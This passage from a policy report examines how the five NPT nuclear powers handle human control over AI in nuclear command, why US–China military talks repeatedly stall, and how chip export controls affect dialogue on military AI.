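China could easily have endorsed the 2022 wording that September, when the final document of the second military AI summit, in Seoul, repeated it almost exactly. Nearly 100 countries took part, but China did not sign, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence at Lima. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" as a general principle for military AI, without singling out nuclear warning or command.

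Russia objected to some of the vocabulary. In its comments on a UN resolution on military AI, it accepted human control over weapons as an important limit and said that the human who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. In its report to the 2026 review conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its top leaders. This wording is broad enough to include warning systems, but Russia didn't say that it does.

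The table compares each government's position with its vote on a UN resolution in 2025.

| Country | Main commitment on human control | Stages it names | UN vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper of 2022, repeated in its 2026 report | Informing and executing the decision | Against |
| United Kingdom | Joint paper of 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Against |
| France | Joint paper of 2022, recalled in its 2026 report | Informing and executing the decision | Against |
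| Russia | Its 2026 report | None; a "decisive role" for humans in general | Against |
| China | Lima sentence of 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |

### The UN resolution on nuclear command

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until governments eliminate all nuclear weapons.

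The Assembly voted 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI-nuclear nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine opponents, so they must have abstained.

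The American motive is the easiest to identify. On a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the US vote on nuclear command as consistent with that outlook and with Trump's aim of winning a race for AI dominance.

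The British and French votes are harder to explain, because they went against a demand that looks much like the two countries' own 2022 promise. Britain and France may have objected to the resolution's scope. The promise covers actions critical to a decision, while the resolution covers entire systems, including equipment that has switched messages between radio links automatically for decades. The two countries may also have disliked the resolution's call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or the fact that the demand came from countries without them. These objections would explain an abstention fairly well, but they seem weak reasons to vote against the resolution unless the three allies mainly wanted to vote together.

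China's abstention doesn't show much more enthusiasm. By abstaining, China avoided both opposing a principle that Xi had endorsed at Lima and supporting wording that went beyond the decision to launch.

### AI under the Chinese and British coordinators

AI features little in public accounts of the P5 process in these years. China's account of the Dubai meeting mentions only doctrine. Britain convened two meetings between September and December 2025, and its report describes exchanges on doctrine, each country's view of strategic risks, and practical steps to reduce them. AI may have come up under the last two topics, but the published part of the report doesn't mention it.

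In April 2026 Shah wrote that the five states had no structured discussion of AI. He wanted Britain to get them to agree to add technical experts to their delegations and perhaps to form a working group that would develop minimum standards "for meaningful human control". Russia had already rejected the use of that phrase in international agreements, so Britain would have needed different wording to avoid a Russian veto.

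Shah was optimistic for a more modest reason, which was that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new risk reduction measures but had recently become willing to discuss particular ones. Later, in *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, the British government told the UN General Assembly that it had used its meetings to promote practical measures, and it backed an American proposal for strategic stability talks among several nuclear powers. If Washington and London pursue those talks outside the P5 process, that process may lose some of the subjects it is best placed to discuss.

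### The 2026 review conference

The review conference opened in New York on April 27, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that humanity must never give up control over nuclear weapons, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026). Over the next four weeks, the conference nearly endorsed that principle but then dropped it.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft of the final document on May 6. It called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many delegations supported this, and that several wanted to add that control must extend to decisions on whether to use them. Several also thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems.

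On May 21 Viet issued a third revision, with 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93. He had replaced all explicit language on human control with a general reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". Hassan Elbahtimy compares the versions in *One Day To Go* (2026) and finds that Viet also weakened the rest of the section on nuclear risk. The earlier text had urged the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as low alert levels and agreements to exchange notices. The new text asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". Perhaps to compensate, Viet moved the line that a nuclear war cannot be won up to the first paragraph.

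InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. No other account confirms this, although it would fit Russia's dislike of undefined terms. If true, Russia blocked a collective promise to do something it had already reported doing itself. The United States had also voted against the UN resolution a few months earlier, so it may have been content to let Russia object.

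Despite the compromise, Viet announced on May 22 that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. He named a sentence on Iran's nuclear program, not AI, as the main obstacle. American diplomats insisted on the sentence and Iran refused it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference was the third in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022.

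The final draft would have added a new procedure that could have helped with AI. At future review conferences, each of the five would have taken questions about its national report, with UN staff collecting questions in advance. A country without nuclear weapons could then have asked Russia what a "decisive role" for humans means, or France which actions it considers critical. Elbahtimy notes that the five had been collectively reluctant to accept such sessions.

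Some of the disputes also divided the five. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) finds that disagreements ran across the P5 this time, whereas Russia alone blocked agreement at the 2022 conference. For example, the United States had accused China of a past nuclear test and proposed a P5 working group on what each country's moratorium on testing allows. Other delegations worried that the five might reinterpret a test ban that everyone else considered settled. A P5 group on AI could raise a similar worry if the five agreed on a weak definition of human control and presented it as the standard.

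### China's case for no first use

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In July 2024 it asked the other four nuclear-weapon states to negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least to issue a joint statement. Beijing argues that such a pledge would lower the risk of nuclear war, weaken the reasons for an arms race and advance disarmament. If no state plans to strike first, none needs to keep forces ready to fire within minutes, and leaders have more time to check a warning.

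The United States rejected a no-first-use pledge in its 2022 policy review as too risky, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. Allies that rely on US nuclear protection have also opposed such a pledge. Britain deliberately leaves unclear when it would use nuclear weapons, and France reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot before a larger attack. Russia promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against China, but the doctrine Putin approved in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia or Belarus.

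Critics also doubt that anybody can rely on a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, but documents found in East German archives after the Cold War suggested that the Warsaw Pact had prepared to use nuclear weapons early. China's defenders could once answer that its forces were consistent with its promise, since it had few missiles and stored most warheads separately. That argument has weakened as China's arsenal has grown and more of it has become ready to launch.

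A no-first-use pledge also wouldn't solve the problem of false alarms. A government that launches because it wrongly believes missiles are on the way will think it is retaliating, but it will have used nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon believes that China is building warning systems that would let it launch before incoming missiles arrive. If so, China's ability to keep its pledge will depend partly on whether its software can distinguish an attack from a satellite launch. That gives Beijing its own reason to discuss human checks on warnings, even if the other four states never accept no first use.

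The 2026 conference made no progress on the question. A comment published with Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026) reports that Viet's second revision removed a call for the five states to promise no first use.

### Who is in the room

The process at least lets all five states discuss these issues together. Presidents and foreign ministers can arrange three-way meetings, as they did in Shenzhen, but these leave out Britain and France, which also operate nuclear submarines and warning arrangements and have both promised more on human control than China has. The process has continued despite the war in Ukraine, changes of government in Washington and the failure of three review conferences.

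Most participants in these talks are diplomats, however, as they were at the US–China talks on AI in Geneva. Shah's proposal to add technical experts would help if governments chose people who knew the military systems and let them speak.

Four nuclear-armed states are absent from these talks. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States and Russia hold about 90 percent of the world's warheads, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), so the four absent states have only a small share. But India and Pakistan exchanged strikes in 2025, and missiles would take only minutes to cross their border, so either country would have very little time to react to a false alarm.

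India and Pakistan both accept the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that decisions on nuclear weapons would "remain under human control". Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to support human control, and it endorsed the Seoul document, which extends that control to informing and executing decisions. On paper, Pakistan has therefore accepted a wider commitment than China or Russia. The five could brief both governments on any work they do on AI, but inviting them to join would be difficult because the NPT doesn't recognize either as a nuclear-weapon state.

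The five tend to agree most easily when other countries try to set rules for them. In 2019 they jointly rejected the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in 2025 none of them supported the UN resolution on nuclear command. They find it harder to agree on new limits for themselves. The Arms Control Association concluded in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had no active discussions on how to put human control into practice. Four months later, the South China Morning Post reported talks on the subject among China, Russia and the United States, but did not mention Britain or France.

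The five could realistically begin with a third edition of the glossary. China has led work on the glossary since 2012, and Russia says it objects to "meaningful human control" because nobody has defined it. The five could define the term for a missile warning, a launch order and a weapon already in flight without accepting a new limit. Where they disagreed, they could print the competing definitions side by side, though even that would need the consent of all five.

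## Why the channels stall

A defense channel can stall because one government stops attending, or because both attend but avoid new subjects. The P5 talks have continued for years without seriously addressing AI. Defense contact between the United States and China has often stopped altogether, usually over Taiwan.

### Twelve interruptions

Most of the details up to 2011 come from *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014), a report for the US Congress. The last two rows show the breaks with Russia.

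| Start; who cut contact | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989; US | Tiananmen crackdown | Military contacts, arms sales | No regular exchanges known | About 4 years | President Clinton's decision to re-engage |
| May 1999; China | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Senior military exchanges | Diplomatic contact | About 8 months | Defense talks in January 2000 |
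| April 2001; US | Collision near Hainan | Ship and aircraft visits, social contacts | Exchanges approved case by case | About 20 months to the next senior defense talks | Followed Jiang Zemin's visit to Texas |
| Autumn 2007; China | Taiwan arms sales | Maritime meeting, port calls in Hong Kong | Defense secretary's visit, senior defense talks | About 4 months | Not explained |
| October 2008; China | Taiwan arms sales | Some exchanges, nonproliferation talks | Anti-piracy coordination off Somalia | About 5 months to the next policy talks | Second trip to Beijing by a Pentagon official |
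| January 2010; China | Taiwan arms sales | Some exchanges, defense secretary's visit | A port call, talks on missing soldiers | 8 to 12 months | Preparations for Hu Jintao's state visit, in part |
| September 2011; China | Taiwan arms sales | A commander's visit, a band tour, two exercises | Senior defense talks | Up to 13 months | The two sides rescheduled most of the events |
| August 2022; China | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Policy talks, maritime meetings, commanders' talks | A defense ministers' meeting in Cambodia | 17 to 25 months | Biden–Xi summit at Woodside |
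| July 2024; China | Taiwan arms sales | Nuclear arms control consultations | Defense talks | No formal resumption announced | – |
| November 2024; China | Taiwan arms sales, according to Beijing | One meeting of defense ministers | The presidents' meeting in Lima | About 10 months until the ministers' next call | Not explained |
| April 2014; NATO | Russia's intervention in Ukraine | Practical cooperation | Ambassadors' channel | Never restored | – |
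| February 2022; US | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Strategic stability talks | Launch notices, emergency lines | Still suspended | – |

Beijing has rarely cut off all military exchanges. In January 2010 it announced that it would postpone "partial" exchanges, but the US aircraft carrier *Nimitz* visited Hong Kong the next month. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, said he knew of no ongoing military activity that Beijing had called off. Most of the exchanges China postponed in 2011 took place in 2012. The new US Pacific commander visited in June, the two navies held their anti-piracy drill in September, and the US Army Band toured China that autumn.

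The break of August 2022 went further. In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China listed three military items it was "canceling" and five others, including climate talks, it was "suspending". The list includes no hotline, although UA.News reports that Beijing suspended one. The first military item is a talk between theater commanders, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW*, an American translation, translates as a single phone call. Beijing may therefore have canceled three particular events and then let the lapse in talks lengthen. The Pentagon complained in an annual report, quoted in Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*, that the PLA had "largely denied, cancelled and ignored" its meetings and requests.

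A call between the two countries' top officers in December 2023 formally ended the standoff, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Important step’: US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024). The talks resumed in stages during 2024, with those between theater commanders, whose forces meet at sea, resuming last.

It is hard to say how much the break in talks reduced safety. ABC News' *China has expanded its nuclear force and strengthened ties to Russia* reports that risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft became less common from late 2023, as talks increased. But the Woodside summit could have led to both the drop in intercepts and the increase in talks.

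Twelve cases are not enough to establish what causes these breaks. Seven of China's eight breaks followed U.S. actions on Taiwan, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a dispute over AI. The table also omits provocations that didn't lead to a break, so it can't show how often an arms sale leads to one. Six explanations are still worth comparing with the record.

### Contact as punishment or leverage

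A government loses little by canceling military talks. Beijing gives up no trade by staying away, and if Washington wants the meetings more, most of the loss falls on Washington. Kan cites a 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organization, which found that PLA leaders regarded the military relationship as a political undertaking rather than one officers ran for military reasons.

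The seven breaks over Taiwan fit this explanation well. The United States has also restricted contact, cutting it in 1989 to punish the Tiananmen crackdown and limiting it in 2001 after the collision near Hainan. A Pentagon memo that year had outlined a complete suspension, but the White House objected. In 2011 a Pentagon official, Michael Schiffer, argued that military contact should be neither a reward nor a punishment, although his own government had used it as both.

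The reason for the refusal of November 2024 is less clear. Washington had just approved selling Taiwan up to about $2 billion of radars and air defenses, and Beijing cited the sales when it refused a meeting between Dong Jun and Lloyd Austin in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) quotes a senior American defense official who doubted this explanation and pointed out that Beijing had earlier cited sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit. A week later the Financial Times reported that Dong was under investigation for corruption, which Beijing denied. If the refusal was a punishment for the sales, it was a very narrow one, because Xi had met Biden in Lima only days before and agreed to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

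The December 2025 arms package is a bigger problem for this explanation. It was worth more than $11 billion, a record for Taiwan. Bereziuk reports in *The US has suspended arms sales to Taiwan* that China responded with sanctions on 20 American defense companies and 10 people, and held exercises around the island. China is not known to have cut any military talks, and the maritime officers met as usual in May.

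A defender of the leverage theory can reply that Beijing had other tools and wanted to protect Trump's upcoming visit. A further arms package worth about $14 billion was also awaiting his approval. A week after the visit, a US official told Congress that the sales were on pause, officially because the weapons were needed for the war with Iran. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory much less useful for forecasting, because the theory can then explain a break in dialogue and the absence of one equally well.

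### The weaker side's interest in secrecy

A weaker armed force has more to lose from openness, because a stronger rival can exploit any weaknesses it finds. Uncertainty can also deter. Kurt Campbell, a former American official, wrote in 2014 that the United States deters by displaying its power, while China deters by leaving others unsure. On this view, the less American officers understand about PLA operations, the better for China.

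The best evidence comes from attempts at nuclear talks. In 2006 the Bush administration invited the commander of China's missile force to visit his American counterpart, and the two presidents discussed the invitation, but the commander never set a date. Officials held one round of expert talks on nuclear strategy in April 2008, and American defense secretaries spent years asking for more. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a PLA researcher, said that Western militaries generally treat transparency as the way to build trust, while the PLA wants trust first.

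The same reasoning would make the PLA reluctant to discuss how often its AI misidentifies ships. American officers might be just as reluctant if their own systems performed badly.

But secrecy can't explain the timing of the breaks, since the PLA also had secrets to protect when the channels were open. The Soviet Navy was also the weaker force in 1972, and it still signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. PLA secrecy is also to some extent negotiable. In 2007 Mullen, then head of the US Navy, postponed a trip to China because his hosts were offering too little access. When he went, they let him board a submarine and watch an exercise, which Kan describes as unprecedented.

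Secrecy is therefore a better explanation for why meetings achieve so little than for why China cancels them. It is probably a serious obstacle to exchanging test results, but not to agreeing on whom to call about a stray drone.

### Safety rules that make American operations easier

American spy planes and ships regularly operate near China's coast. If both sides follow rules for passing each other safely, the Americans can continue at less risk, but China sees no less of the activity it objects to. Beijing therefore has some reason to keep encounters uncomfortable. Washington could reply that a collision would kill Chinese crews too, but it would still be asking China to reduce the risks of an operation China wants to stop.

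The two governments also disagree about how far from its coast a country may legally restrict foreign military activity. China claims this right throughout its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States accepts it only within 12. At a maritime meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, American officers complained about unsafe interceptions. According to Kan, the PLA officers rejected the idea that a collision could be an accident and blamed American operations for any risk. The former Pentagon official Randy Schriver concluded that China was more interested in ending American reconnaissance than in the maritime agreement it had signed.

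The agreements of 2014 are hard to reconcile with this view. In 2012 the PLA Navy blocked a multilateral code for encounters at sea, but it approved the code two years later. The two defense ministries adopted their own rules in November 2014, while the reconnaissance continued. China's interests may have been changing. Its navy was sailing farther from home and had sent ships into the American economic zones around Hawaii and Guam, and rules on how navies treat each other's ships would also protect its own spy ships.

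China accepted the rules partly because they were weak and it could denounce the reconnaissance anyway. In 2008 and 2009, the PLA also tried to shift the maritime meetings away from operational safety and toward policy disputes and planning exercises, but the Americans resisted.

This explanation may be important for uncrewed spy boats and aircraft. But it can't account for the lack of military talks on AI in missile warning centers, because those centers don't operate off another country's coast.

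### Disagreement over what military AI is

Officials may find it hard to put military AI on an agenda when they don't agree on what it includes. Few armed forces would agree to report failures of military AI if the term covered every program that sorts satellite images. A definition limited to weapons that nobody can recall, as in China's proposed ban, would leave out most of the systems that worry American officers. The AI incident channel has this problem because neither government's published text defines an incident.

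Still, governments often leave words undefined when they want an agreement. The Lima sentence doesn't define human control, and American negotiators in 1972 deliberately gave no distance for "well clear." Washington has also given way over a name. According to Kan, China preferred to call a set of high-level talks a "strategic" dialogue, while the Bush administration called it a "senior" dialogue. The Obama administration adopted the Chinese word, and the talks continued.

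Disagreement over words probably slows detailed work, but it is a weak explanation for two armed forces never having scheduled a first meeting on AI. Vague terms may be more dangerous in a procedure than in a presidential statement, since an officer who has to report "AI incidents" within an hour needs to know what counts. That is a reason to start the talks with definitions, and scholars from both countries have already drafted glossaries.

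### No way to verify a promise about software

Inspecting military software could expose secrets, as Colin Kahl warned. It also wouldn't show what a drone will run later, because a government could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

Watching the drone's behavior helps only with common faults. Suppose a navigation program makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 encounters and a rival navy observes 200 of them. The chance that it sees even one mistake is

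1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, it would need to watch about 30,000 encounters. These figures are invented, but an update to the program would make the navy start counting again in any case.

This is a strong reason not to expect a treaty banning particular kinds of military software. It doesn't explain why the two militaries haven't discussed AI at all, because incident reports and agreed radio frequencies don't require inspections, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement had no inspectors.

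China and the United States have made a promise of this kind before. In June 1998 President Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither side could check the other's targeting, because a missile's target is data in a computer. Kan notes that the promise was symbolic and lacked implementation. The Pentagon also called it symbolic but claimed it had reassured both sides.

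The 1998 promise shows that governments sometimes make commitments they can't verify. It also gives good reason to doubt the value of such commitments, because neither government had to give up any capability and either could have broken the promise without the other noticing.

### Domestic limits on contact

Officers can't discuss a subject if their country's laws or leaders forbid it. PLA officers need political approval, and the recent dismissals have given them more reason to be careful. Congress has restricted the US military's contact with the PLA since the 1990s.

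Pressure from Congress helped close one channel that resembled a technical exchange. In 1994 US Defense Secretary William Perry and a general in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) set up a commission to help Chinese arms factories move into civilian production. Members of the House feared that the commission would subsidize companies tied to the PLA. Congress demanded regular reports, and Perry closed the commission in July 1996.

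The main restriction is a law of October 1999, Section 1201 of that year's defense authorization act. It forbids the defense secretary to authorize contact that would endanger national security by giving the PLA "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 areas. Several of these could include AI:

- nuclear operations;
- surveillance and reconnaissance;
- experiments in joint warfare and other work on transforming warfare;
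- "other advanced capabilities" of the armed forces;
- classified or restricted information;
- access to Defense Department laboratories.

The only exceptions are for humanitarian and search and rescue work. A cautious Pentagon lawyer could cite this list to stop almost any demonstration of military AI. PLA officers have long called the law one of the American "obstacles" to better relations, along with arms sales to Taiwan and reconnaissance near China.

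But the law's wording allows conversation and bans only inappropriate exposure. In January 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that no current exchange came close to what the law would prohibit. The Pentagon had been asking for more talks on nuclear strategy, although nuclear operations are on the law's list. In 2009 it took a Chinese general to the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, and in 2011 it showed the PLA's chief of general staff a Predator drone. Kan records these visits without suggesting that they broke the law.

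The legal restrictions don't explain any of the 12 breaks, but they may discourage officials even from contacts that are allowed. Members of Congress criticized both the 2011 tour and Mullen's return visit to China, and few officers want to explain to a committee why they discussed AI with the PLA. In 2014 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested that Congress might relax the restrictions, so he evidently thought they could matter. They would matter much more for a joint test of drone software than for an exchange of definitions.

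### Chip export controls and AI

Neither government is known to have cut a military channel because of an AI system, an AI accident or a dispute over military AI. The triggers in the table are a crackdown, a bombing, a collision, Taiwan and Ukraine. This is only mildly reassuring, because the armed forces have officially discussed AI so little that there were almost no talks on it to interrupt.

American controls on chip exports are the hardest dispute to set aside. Officials can discuss drones without discussing Taiwan, but the chip controls concern AI directly. When the US Commerce Department introduced the main controls in October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced chips to improve its autonomous military systems and make faster military decisions. An American officer who asks how the PLA tests its AI is therefore asking about technology the United States is trying to stop the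 PLA from building. Chinese officers may reasonably suspect that their answers will help Washington design the next set of controls.

The timing of US chip export controls doesn't show that they had much effect on military contact. China had already canceled its main defense talks with the United States two months before the 2022 controls. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, and Xi agreed to restore the talks the next month. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to chips again. American officers still met the PLA Navy in Shanghai two days later, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the next day.

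Civilian talks on AI may be more vulnerable. At Geneva in 2024 the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss the controls and the Americans refused, which may be why no second round followed. The exchange due by November 2026, which neither government is known to have confirmed, is another possible example. There is no evidence yet that Beijing postponed it because of the new chip rules, but if it did, that would be the first known interruption caused by a dispute over AI.

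Some Americans would argue that the controls serve the same purpose as the talks, because if China has fewer advanced chips, it may field fewer dangerous systems and Washington will have less to negotiate about. That could be true of very large models, but a drone or a program that sorts radar signals may need only modest chips. The controls could also make the PLA more willing to deploy systems before testing them properly, since testing uses scarce computing power.

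In September 2026 Scott Bessent and He Lifeng left chip controls out of their first discussion of AI, and their presidents approved a dialogue within days. So talks can start before the dispute over chip controls is settled. It is much less certain that they can continue while Washington keeps tightening the controls.

### Which channels lasted

It would be convenient if governments kept the channels that prevented the most accidents. The record is more mixed.

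| Channel | Level | Publicity | Operational use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet naval reviews | Admirals | Low | High | Continued after Afghanistan and the 1983 airliner shootdown |
| US–Russian launch notices | Duty officers | Very low | High | Continued after 2022 |
| US–China talks on missing American soldiers | Officials and archivists | Low | None | Continued in 2010 |
| US–China maritime meetings | Captains to admirals | Moderate | High | No meetings in 2007; China canceled them in 2022 |
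| US–China commanders' talks | Theater commanders | Moderate | High | Canceled in 2022, last to return |
| US–China defense ministers' meetings | Ministers | High | Low | China refused in 2010 and 2024 |
| US–Russia stability talks | Deputy ministers | High | Low | Suspended in 2022 |

Being useful in operations wasn't enough to protect a channel. Beijing canceled the US–China maritime meetings in 2022, even though they deal with the same dangers as the US–Soviet naval reviews. The most likely difference is that the Soviet Navy gained prestige from its reviews, whereas the PLA Navy blamed Washington for many of the encounters. The talks on missing soldiers complicate this explanation, because China continued them in 2010 even though they mainly served an American request.

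Explanations based on rank and publicity fit the record somewhat better. Ministers attract reporters, so refusing to meet one sends a clear political message, while few people would notice if a duty officer stopped sending notices. But high-level meetings also tend to be the most public, and seven channels are too few to separate the effect of rank from that of publicity. The 2022 list shows that Beijing can also protest by publicly cancelling a quiet channel.

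Presidents put AI on the agenda and every meeting about it attracts attention, so a formal military dialogue on AI would be an obvious thing for Beijing to cancel after the next large arms sale to Taiwan. Beijing would have less to gain by canceling a discussion of uncrewed boats within the existing maritime meetings, though it canceled those meetings in 2022.
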